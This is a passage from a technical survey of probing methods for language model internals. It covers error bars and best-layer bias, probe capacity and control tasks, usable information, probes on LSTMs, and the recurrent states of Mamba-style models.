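A location given as a fraction of depth also doesn't show how closely the readings were spaced. Massoli and colleagues compared their looped models with untied models of equal effective depth, but they took readings after every layer in the untied models and only after every eleventh layer in the looped models. For one four-loop model, the 50% point fell at or before the first reading, so its reported location of 25% is an upper limit.

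Acharya and colleagues probed 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models, so the probed layers were about 8% of the depth apart. For one property, they measured the depth at which a probe at the answer position overtook a probe on the word itself. The median was 77% in the eight smaller models and 59% in the eight larger ones. They do not count this as a finding because the difference is only about two probed layers and three similar comparisons were inconclusive.

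### Error bars and the best layer

The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% accuracy on 1,000 examples, it is 0.013, so the 95% interval is about 77.5% to 82.5%.

Test examples for probes are often not independent. A study may collect four answers to each question, and all four may be wrong because the question is hard. If the four answers to each of 1,000 questions were always all right or all wrong, treating the 4,000 answers as independent would give a standard error half its true size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on standard language model evaluations. Accounting for groups of related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test.

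A bootstrap over whole questions deals with this and works for both AUROC and accuracy. The researcher draws as many questions as the test set contains, allowing repeats, keeps every answer to each one, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* resamples questions in this way, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same for questions with several paraphrases.

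Probes at two layers usually face the same test questions and find many of the same ones hard. A paired comparison takes advantage of this. If r is the correlation between their scores on individual questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r SE₁ SE₂)

When two probes are scored on the same test set, with standard errors of 0.02 each and a correlation of 0.9 between the scores, the standard error of the difference is 0.009, compared with 0.028 for unrelated test sets. A bootstrap accounts for this correlation if it uses the same draws for both probes. Two layers can therefore differ clearly even if their confidence intervals overlap. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) cites overlapping intervals as evidence that its chosen layer was about as good as the best one, but the small gap between the layers, at most 0.006 in AUROC, is better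 evidence.

Two probes may perform differently even when the interval for the difference in their scores contains zero. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a layer 16 probe trained on loop 4 and tested on loop 1 scored 0.021 lower than a probe trained on loop 1, with an interval from 0.057 lower to 0.015 higher. This result is compatible with no loss and with a loss as large as 0.057.

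Resampling test questions does not account for other sources of random variation. In a further test from the same work, adding hidden states to a baseline raised AUROC by 0.052 to 0.064, depending on an arbitrary detail of how the software split the questions for cross-validation. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 such splits. Retraining the language model can change the results much more. Sesodia and colleagues trained one looped model from five random seeds, and on four-step walks the answer's onset came at layers 16, 20, 20, 28 and 32. Resampling within a single model could not have revealed that spread, and large released models usually have only one training run to study.

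Error bars over seeds also need a label. Those in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) show one standard deviation across three seeds, and a 95% confidence interval for the mean would be about two and a half times as wide.

Picking the best layer biases the reported score upward. Suppose all 96 points in Ouro-1.4B had a true accuracy of 70%, with independent errors of two percentage points. The highest score would be about 75% on average. Scores from neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but a model with more layers still has more chances of a lucky score. Onsets are biased early, since one lucky early score can pass the threshold. Testing 96 points at the 5% level would produce about five false positives if nothing were readable. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all the comparisons made, not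 only those a researcher chooses to report.

Choosing the layer on data separate from the test data corrects the best-layer bias. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses it by cross-validation within the training set. Acharya and colleagues chose the layer for each test fold from its scores on the other folds, and found that using the peak layer's accuracy instead would have raised the result by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Their method doesn't remove the bias completely, because the probes that produced the other folds' scores had trained partly on the test fold.

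The choice of layer can matter far more when a probe has to work on a new kind of text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical statements in textbook style and tested them on other styles. AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 outside the textbook style when the best layer was picked separately for each style. It fell by 0.160 when the layer was picked using only textbook data, the only data available before a new style is encountered.

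## Probe capacity: when the classifier does the work itself

Suppose a recurrent state stores two yes-or-no facts as two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the label is whether exactly one of the facts is true. A linear probe cannot learn this label because no straight line separates the "yes" cases, (0, 1) and (1, 0), from the "no" cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1). But a probe that is a tiny neural network can add the two numbers to get s and calculate max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1), which is 1 for the "yes" cases and 0 for the "no" cases. This probe would score 100% even if the language model had never compared the two facts, because the probe makes the comparison itself.

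With enough capacity and training data, a classifier can compute any label itself, as long as the state still distinguishes the inputs, which it usually does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard text-generating transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different state at its last token, before and after training. They found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm also rebuilt the exact prompt from the states at all its positions.

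The theorem assumes exact numbers, but a state of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds only 32,768 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry 15.6 bits, so the state cannot have a different value for every possible prompt once prompts exceed about 2,100 tokens. For shorter prompts, the state likely contains almost any information the prompt determines. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the difficulty is recovering that information efficiently.

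### What a later loop can add

The mutual information I(Y; H) is the number of bits that a perfect reader could learn about a label Y from a state H. The data-processing inequality limits what further computation can do. If a model computes Z from H, with no other source of information about Y, then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; H)

In a carry loop such as Ouro's, let Hᵣ stand for the states of all tokens together after r loops. Each loop computes Hᵣ₊₁ from Hᵣ using fixed weights, so for any label that the prompt determines,

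I(Y; H₀) ≥ I(Y; H₁) ≥ I(Y; H₂) ≥ …

This holds even when the model looks up a fact stored in its weights. Merin's sentences about capitals never mention the country, but the city's name determines it. A perfect reader would already know every city's country, so by this measure the model's lookup adds nothing.

The inequality does not apply to the state at a single token, because attention or a new word can add information. A re-read loop receives the prompt again, so it can recover something that an earlier loop discarded. Similarly, an LSTM that has lost the fact that the subject was plural can recover it from the verb "are".

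In a looped transformer, however, when a probe's score at one position rises after the first loop, the information there has usually become easier to read rather than newly arrived. Ouro-1.4B's first loop is an ordinary 24-layer transformer, so the reasoning of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that its last-token state should already distinguish different prompts. Later loops can therefore add little information, but they can change its form.

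### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a formal measure of what a limited reader can extract. Their example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. The mutual information between the messages and the sender's plans is just as high before decryption as after it, but a reader without unlimited computing power learns almost nothing until someone decrypts them. They therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted readers:

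H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) that any reader f in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the functions in V do not receive X. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, a linear probe's readable bits estimate I_V.

If the two facts in the opening example are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, the state holds 1 bit of information about the label, but a linear probe can use none of it. If the next layer compares the two facts and stores the result as a third number, a linear probe can use the full bit, while the mutual information between the state and the label stays at 1 bit.

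I_V is never negative because the definition requires that a reader can ignore X and make a fixed prediction. A linear probe can do this by setting its weights to zero. The logit lens has no weights to adjust, so it can't, which is how it could score −94 bits on the invented biographies in Massoli and colleagues' study. A trained probe can also score below zero on held-out data if it overfits. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of an estimate of I_V from n examples. The limit typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is looser for more complex families of readers.

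### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against restricting probes. For any probe with cross-entropy CE,

I(Y; H) ≥ H(Y) − CE

The gap between the two sides is the probe's error, so the best-performing probe gives the best estimate of the information in the state. On this view, finding linguistic structure in a state is the same as learning the task from it.

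The experiment compared BERT's states with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. Each estimate used whichever of 50 trained probes did best on validation data. In English, a word's part of speech carried 3.61 bits of information. The probe left 0.23 bits unexplained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so context added 0.16 bits. BERT did better in five of eleven languages. In theory it can never do worse, because its states also identify the word, so where it did worse, the cause was the difficulty of training probes on limited data.

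Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that if every sentence gets different states, a perfect probe would learn exactly as much about grammar from BERT's states as from the sentences themselves, so it would measure a property of the language and nothing about BERT. Such a probe, applied to the states of all tokens in a looped transformer, would give the same result after every loop as long as the states still distinguished the prompts, whatever the loops computed. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

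Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional probing* that usable information gives a reason to limit a probe's capacity. If every sentence is given its own serial number, the numbers have as much mutual information with any label as BERT's states do, but they are far less useful. The paper treats the choice of V, the family of allowed probes, as a hypothesis about how a model stores the information. This approach is better for finding out when a value becomes readable, because a probe with no limits could have read it from the start.

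### Control tasks

Even a restricted probe may get part of its score from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this and tried it on ELMo, which feeds word vectors into two LSTM layers. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in roughly the same proportions as the real tags, and kept it fixed, so that if "cat" draws "adverb", it is labelled an adverb in every sentence.

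No rule of grammar helps with these labels. The probe has to identify the word from the state and remember its tag. Since the tags are consistent, it can also get test sentences right, as long as their words occurred in training. For ELMo's first LSTM layer, the accuracy on each task and the selectivity (the gap between them) were, in per cent:

| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
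|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | default, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | default, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the network with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the network also learned 92.8% of the random tags. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags.

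Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also raised selectivity in some settings. Dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrict probes, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of both networks. Stopping training early had little effect on this task. No method worked across a broad range of settings, so researchers need to measure selectivity rather than assume a standard restriction will ensure it.

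More complex probes were more accurate on a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on a control task. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. After Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, a network with two hidden layers was still more accurate than the bilinear probe, at 92.8% against 91.0%. They concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

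Hewitt and Liang also found that ELMo's layers rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, the first layer had an accuracy of 97.2% and a selectivity of 26.0, while the second had 96.6% and 31.4. An untrained LSTM layer on top of ELMo's word vectors came close in accuracy, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6. They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that its probe predicted the tags partly from the words' identities.

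Hewitt and colleagues later tested this explanation. They trained one linear probe on the word vector and the layer's state together, trained another on the word vector alone, and subtracted the second score from the first. The difference measures only what the layer adds to the word vector, so a layer isn't penalized for discarding the word's identity. When they compared each layer directly with the word vector, the first layer had an advantage of 0.20 bits on detailed part-of-speech tags and the second had 0.16. With the combined probe, the figures were 0.21 and 0.20.

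Word identity had therefore distorted the comparison, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, but the second layer's higher selectivity did not mean it held more information about parts of speech. The same method would suit a carry loop, where giving the probe both the starting state and a later one would show how much the loops make readable beyond what was readable at the start.

### When the state helps with random labels

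A probe's score on a control task depends on the states as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them, which would mean that a probe should do equally well with any states. But training GPT-2 made the task easier in *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022), which compared the trained model with a copy whose weights were random. Logistic regression predicted 48.75% of the random tags from the trained model and 35.76% from the random one. A network probe predicted 69.58% and 45.71%.

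The choice of test can reverse a ranking of probes. Li and colleagues tested a method that adds trainable vectors before the text and has GPT-2 output the tag. Its selectivity was only 19.80, compared with 40.81 for logistic regression, which suggests that the method learns much of the task itself. But on the real tags with the random model, it scored 13.14%, barely better than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), while logistic regression scored 38.84%. By this test, logistic regression learns more of the task itself.

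Pimentel and colleagues add that selectivity penalises memorisation, although people also memorise much of what they know about a language. This matters for the results in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, where Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and for its dictionary form. Selectivity was mostly 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but near zero for the dictionary form, even though linear probes identified the dictionary form with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in the earliest layers. Li and Subramani attribute the near-zero selectivity to memorisation. But a word almost always has the same dictionary form, just as it always has the same control label, so selectivity would be low no matter how clearly the state identified the word.

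### What each control rules out

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across examples | Luck and unequal classes | The probe computes the label itself |
| A fixed random label for each word | A memorised list of words explains the score | The probe learns a rule that the model does not use |
| The same probe on an untrained model | The input and the architecture explain the score | The probe finishes a calculation that the trained model only began |
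| Low rank or few hidden units | A large memorised list | Small calculations, such as comparing two facts |
| Few training examples | Anything that takes many examples to learn | Simple rules that the probe learns quickly |

Sesodia and colleagues use shuffled labels to calculate selectivity in their looped transformers, but this does not test probe capacity. When labels are shuffled across unrelated examples, no pattern carries over to the test data, so even a huge network will do no better than chance. Selectivity is then roughly accuracy minus chance. Their study limits capacity by using linear probes.

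*Refit the Probe* (2026) probed transformers and Mamba models on tasks such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. As a control, it swapped whole sequences of labels between texts. Average accuracy on this control stayed within 0.003 of a baseline that used only the position in the text, which shows how little the control depends on the state. The paper also tried a neural network in place of the linear probe. In one case where the linear probe scored only 0.560, the network scored 0.525, so the restriction to linear probes did not explain the poor result.

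The result of a shuffled-label control also depends on which labels are shuffled together. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought would succeed. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffled the real labels within each position, so a probe could learn only each position's success rate. Similarly, if a model is usually wrong on loop 1 and right on loop 4, a probe shared across loops could do well by recognising the loop. Shuffling labels within each loop would show how well it can do this way.

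The untrained-model baseline can be surprisingly strong. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained neural network probes on LSTMs. With all the probe's training data, an untrained LSTM reached 93.8% accuracy on parts of speech, about 3 points below the best trained model. The gap was about 8 points on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical tags. With 1% of the data, the untrained LSTM fell to 74.5% on parts of speech, below the 81.8% from guessing each word's most common tag. The best trained model still reached 94.8%.

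Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes on the untrained LSTM recognised neighbouring words and memorised which tags went with them. In a further test, the untrained LSTM identified neighbouring words better than every trained one did, which supported this explanation. Voita and Titov found that description length, which rewards learning from few examples, also clearly separates trained from random versions of ELMo.

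*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses untrained networks as a general test of interpretability methods. Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. Similarly, a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT with random weights. The paper also suggests randomising a single block or testing a partly trained model. Randomising only the shared block of a looped transformer, while keeping its trained word vectors, would show how much of a probe's score comes from the trained loops.

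Limits on rank and training data have weaknesses. Massoli and colleagues limited the rank of their tuned lens, which restricts how much it can rearrange a state. But a neural network probe with a small hidden layer can still do small calculations. The calculation at the start of this section needs only two hidden units, so a limit of ten would not prevent it. A small training set can also keep a probe from finding information that is in the state, and Hewitt and Liang found that it greatly reduced accuracy on the grammatical dependency task.

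### How recent studies handle capacity

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents control tasks as the answer to the capacity problem. It takes high selectivity to mean that the states encode the property. This is too strong, because a probe with two hidden units could compare the two facts perfectly but could not memorise random tags for thousands of words. Its selectivity would be high even if the language model had not made the comparison.

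Checking for low selectivity has still prevented mistakes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), network probes seemed to recover the colours of objects from six models, with the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. But there were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by always listing the common ones. The controls matched or beat the real probes on every model, scoring 0.882 against 0.824 on one Llama model, and the study rejected all six results.

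Selectivity can also take odd values during training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked it while two Pythia language models were trained. For two properties of sentence structure, it rose steadily but was negative at every checkpoint. In some other tasks, the control probe was tested on words that were not in its training data, and it did so badly that selectivity exceeded the real score. The control scores changed little during training, so for many tasks the selectivity curve was almost the real-score curve shifted up or down. The study dated the emergence of a property by the steepest rise in the curve, which such a shift does not affect, although it would have moved an onset defined by a fixed threshold.

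Capacity matters much less when the purpose is prediction. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses probes to help manage an AI agent's memory. It compares a 4,097-parameter linear probe with a 1,049,089-parameter network, and uses the network as its reference because the network had the highest F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. For a controller, it makes no difference whether the language model or the probe did the computation, as long as the predictions stay accurate on new data.

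## Models that read word by word: LSTMs and state-space models

A recurrent network has a new state after every word it reads, so a hypothesis about what it keeps track of must specify a value after every word. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) tested such hypotheses with probes they called diagnostic classifiers. They worked out what value a variable should have after each word, then trained a probe to predict those values from the network's states.

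Their network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate memory cell. It read sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and learned to give the result at the end, using a state of only 15 numbers. It could have done this in two ways. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results until the bracket closes. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. After reading the 3, the recursive strategy would hold −1, the value of 2 − 3. The cumulative strategy would hold 6, the value of 5 − 2 + 3, because the minus sign before the brackets reverses the signs inside them.

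Hupkes and colleagues trained probes for both series of values, keeping them linear so that they would not do the arithmetic themselves. On 5,000 sums with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the running totals and 0.52 with the recursive values. On sums of the same length, another probe identified with 93% accuracy whether the network should be adding or subtracting. The GRU therefore seemed to follow something close to the cumulative strategy. But the running total read by the probe changed smoothly, while the true total stays constant for several symbols and then jumps. The probes also did badly on sums whose brackets nest to the right, which should be the easiest for the cumulative strategy because they don't require it to remember earlier signs.

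### Singular or plural

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (*Under the Hood*, 2018) applied diagnostic classifiers to an existing English LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units to study how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must be singular although the nearest noun, "cars", is plural. A noun like this, whose number differs from the subject's, is called an attractor.

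They ran the model on 1,000 training sentences with five words between subject and verb. At every word they stored the hidden state, the memory cell and the three gates of both layers, and labelled them with the number of the sentence's main verb. This gave them ten probes, one for each component of each layer. They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the model preferred the right verb and sentences where it preferred the wrong one. Mean accuracy, with chance at 0.50, was:

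| Component | Lower layer, right verb | Lower layer, wrong verb | Upper layer, right verb | Upper layer, wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Grammatical number was easier to read from the upper layer, and much easier when the model went on to choose the right verb. The test sets had only 50 to 100 sentences each, so the gap of 0.01 between the upper layer's hidden state and memory cell means little. The averages also don't show that accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and the verb, and lower in between.

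### A code that changes after the subject

The dip between subject and verb was puzzling because the model usually chose the right verb, so it must have kept the subject's number somehow. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that the model stored the number differently at the words in between. To test this, they trained a separate probe on the upper layer's memory cell at each word position from subject to verb, then tested each probe at all the positions. Neuroscientists call the resulting table of accuracies a temporal generalization matrix. Its diagonal shows how well each probe does at its own position. A high value off the diagonal means that a probe trained at one position also works at another, so the model stores the number in a similar way at both.

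In every test sentence, the attractor came three words after the subject and the verb came six words after the subject. When the model chose the right verb, a probe trained at one word between the subject and verb also worked well at the others, though slightly less well at the attractor. Probes trained at the subject or at the verb worked poorly elsewhere. The LSTM therefore used at least two codes, a short-lived one around the subject and a more stable one that carried the number forward. The probe trained four words after the subject worked best across all positions.

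When the model chose the wrong verb, the probe's accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before the attractor had appeared. After the attractor, it fell below chance. A yes-or-no probe that is wrong more than half the time has found a signal for the opposite answer, so the states still held information about number, although Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that they did not. The memory cell had more likely taken on the attractor's number, which would also explain the wrong verb.

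### Correcting the state

Since many errors seemed to begin at the subject, Giulianelli and colleagues tried to correct the state there. They stopped the LSTM after the subject, applied probes to the hidden states and memory cells of both layers, and moved each state slightly in the direction that brought its probe's prediction closer to the correct number. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual. For a logistic regression probe with cross-entropy loss, this kind of update is

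h′ = h + η (y − p) w

where y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, p is the probe's probability of plural, w is its weights, and η is the step size, which they set to 0.5. Take the earlier two-number probe with weights (2, −1) and bias −0.5. It gave the state (0.2, 0.9) a plural probability of 0.27. If the subject is in fact plural, the update moves the state to (0.93, 0.53), and the probability rises to 0.70.

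On a standard agreement test, the correction raised the model's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the original ones. The test has only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first gain amounts to three more correct answers, 35 instead of 32. The 369 nonsense versions are better evidence because there are more of them, and the number correct rose from 261 to 279, although they all derive from the same 41 sentences.

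The correction also lasted, with probes reading the right number more accurately at later words, even from the gates, which the researchers had not changed directly. The model's predictions for other words barely changed. These results are evidence that the LSTM uses the information the probes read. The correction is not a practical way to improve the model, because the researcher has to supply the correct number.

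### Two units that carry the number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for individual units that encode grammatical number in the same LSTM. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how well the model still chose between singular and plural verbs. Only two units, both in the upper layer, consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the hardest sentences when zeroed. Zeroing unit 988 affected accuracy only for singular subjects, and zeroing unit 776 only for plural ones.

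| Sentence type | Full model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |

The gates of these units worked much as the LSTM equations suggest. When the model read a subject with the grammatical number that a unit tracked, the input gate opened and the unit stored the number. The input gate then stayed nearly closed and the forget gate stayed close to 1, so the next noun did not overwrite it. The unit's output weights pushed singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions. Another unit, which tracked sentence structure, had strong connections to both number units.

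Removing a single unit had little effect when subject and verb were close together, so the subject's grammatical number also had to be stored elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations at the subject and tested it on later words, using sentences whose two nouns differed in number. When the probe used only the two number units, its AUROC stayed high throughout the sentence. When it used the rest of the network, its AUROC was fairly high up to the second "the" and then fell to about 0 at the second noun, so these units held the number of the latest noun.

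This probably explains part of the change in encoding that Giulianelli and colleagues found. A probe trained on the whole state at the subject can rely on any unit that holds the subject's number at that point, including units that the next noun will overwrite.

### When a linear probe misses part of the state

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. An encoder read the sequence into a state of 256 numbers, and a decoder wrote the output from that state. All the networks performed the task perfectly, so the states must have held every symbol and its position. Linear probes identified nearly all the symbols in the simplest networks but missed some positions in GRUs and LSTMs.

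Zhang and McCoy then approximated the states with a formula. They gave each symbol a vector f and each position a vector r, multiplied them to get a table of numbers f rᵀ, added the tables for all six positions, and converted the sum into a state with a single linear map. Given these approximations instead of the real states, the decoder still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. The linear probe had therefore scored low even though the symbols were present and the decoder could use them.

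### States that are matrices

Many recent recurrent models store their memory as a sum of such tables. In linear attention, each token produces a key k, a value v and a query q, all of them vectors. The state S is a matrix, to which the model adds v kᵀ at every token. The output is S q. *OSDN* (2026) lists the update rules of several models of this kind:

| Model | State update | What happens to old content |
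|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ | It stays |
| RWKV-6 | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) + vₜ kₜᵀ | It fades, at a different rate in each column |
| DeltaNet | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ | The new value replaces the old one under the same key |
| Gated DeltaNet | Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ | It fades, and new values replace old ones |

Suppose a text says the apple is red and the plum is blue. If the keys for "apple" and "plum" have length 1 and are at right angles, the state is v_red k_appleᵀ + v_blue k_plumᵀ, and the query k_apple returns exactly v_red. If the text later says the apple has turned green, linear attention returns v_red + v_green, while DeltaNet with β = 1 returns only v_green.

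To probe a matrix state S, researchers usually flatten it into one long list of numbers. A linear probe on this list can read the value stored under a fixed key k, because uᵀ S k is a weighted sum of the entries of S when the vectors u and k don't change. But if the key changes from prompt to prompt, the right weights change too, and a single linear probe has fixed weights. The model multiplies the state by a new query at every token, so it can retrieve in one step a value that a linear probe may fail to find.

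Researchers can also probe a layer's output, computed after the query has selected information from the state, or the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output. Both are much smaller than the state. In one Mamba-2 model with 8 billion weights, each layer's state has 1,048,576 numbers and the residual stream has 4,096. The residual stream belongs to a single token, while the state carries information from the whole text so far.

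### Lenses on the residual stream

The logit lens and the tuned lens transfer easily to these models because their layers add to the residual stream as transformer layers do. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and a version of RWKV with three billion weights. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

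In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses returned the token the model had just read instead of a prediction of the next one. Mamba uses the same table of vectors to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, so an input vector that the early layers have barely changed still scores highest for its own token.

Ordinary linear probes also worked on Mamba's residual stream. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba model and a similar transformer to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes for the correct answer on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. Averaged across tasks, logistic regression probes reached an AUROC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. Mamba's scores varied widely by task, with 0.97 on one and about 0.5 on some of the arithmetic ones.

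### A state that seemed empty

Reading Mamba's recurrent state directly has given less consistent results. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tested whether the final state of Mamba-130M could serve as a summary of a sentence. On CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not, their probe classified all 1,043 validation sentences as acceptable, although 322 were not. Its Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for uninformative ones, was 0.000 with all three random seeds. A probe on the average of the model's outputs over all tokens scored 0.253.

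Wagh and Singh attribute this to the final states of different sentences pointing in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.999. They argue that the probe therefore received almost the same input every time and could only learn to guess the more common class.

This explanation can't be complete, because a probe on the same kind of state classified film reviews as positive or negative with 79.0% accuracy, against 84.4% for the averaged outputs. That test used a single seed, but a probe given a constant input would have done no better than guessing. High cosine similarity can mean that all the states share a large component. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the sign of the second number separates them. Standardising each coordinate across the training set would remove the shared component. Wagh and Singh instead normalised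 each vector separately, which leaves it in.

Two other choices limit what we can conclude from the result about linear readability. The probe that failed was a small neural network with a hidden layer of 256 units, not a linear probe. Before probing, Wagh and Singh also averaged the state over one of its two dimensions, which has 16 entries in this model, and so discarded any information in the differences between those entries.

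Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, show how much the complete states of a model of this size can hold. They had a frozen Mamba model read a text, copied its states into a second Mamba model, and trained the second model to reproduce the text. For the model with 130 million weights, the overlap between original and reconstruction (ROUGE F1) was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of four tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256, so the final states of short sentences retain much of the text.

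A decoder that is a language model can guess some words from context, so these scores may overstate what the states hold. Numbers are harder to guess and had the highest omission rate of any part of speech. In news texts of 256 tokens, the reconstructions from the smallest model left out 50.8% of numbers, compared with 22.7% for a model with 1.4 billion weights.

### Intermediate concepts in the state

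Wang and Reid (2026) compared the recurrent state directly with the residual stream, and the results favoured the state. Their paper, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the derivative-based lens from their work on looped transformers to Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3. In six kinds of task, they looked for concepts that a model needs to reach an answer but does not have to write.

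Each concept's score depends on its best rank among all vocabulary tokens at any layer. The score is 1 if the concept ranks first, about 0.5 if it ranks tenth, and 0 if it never reaches the top hundred. In Mamba-2, the state lens scored higher than the residual lens on all six kinds of task. It averaged 0.795 against the residual lens's 0.460 on the order of operations in arithmetic, and 0.706 against 0.303 on correcting typing errors. But on poetry the state lens scored only 0.101, 0.052 above a control that scrambled the order of the state's numbers.

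The state and the residual stream also held partly different information. On multi-step questions, the residual lens scored 0.475, the state lens 0.557 and a combination of the two 0.679. Combining the residual stream with a scrambled state scored 0.431, so the larger input alone does not explain the gain. The combined lens beat the residual lens on at least five of the six kinds of task in every Mamba model tested.

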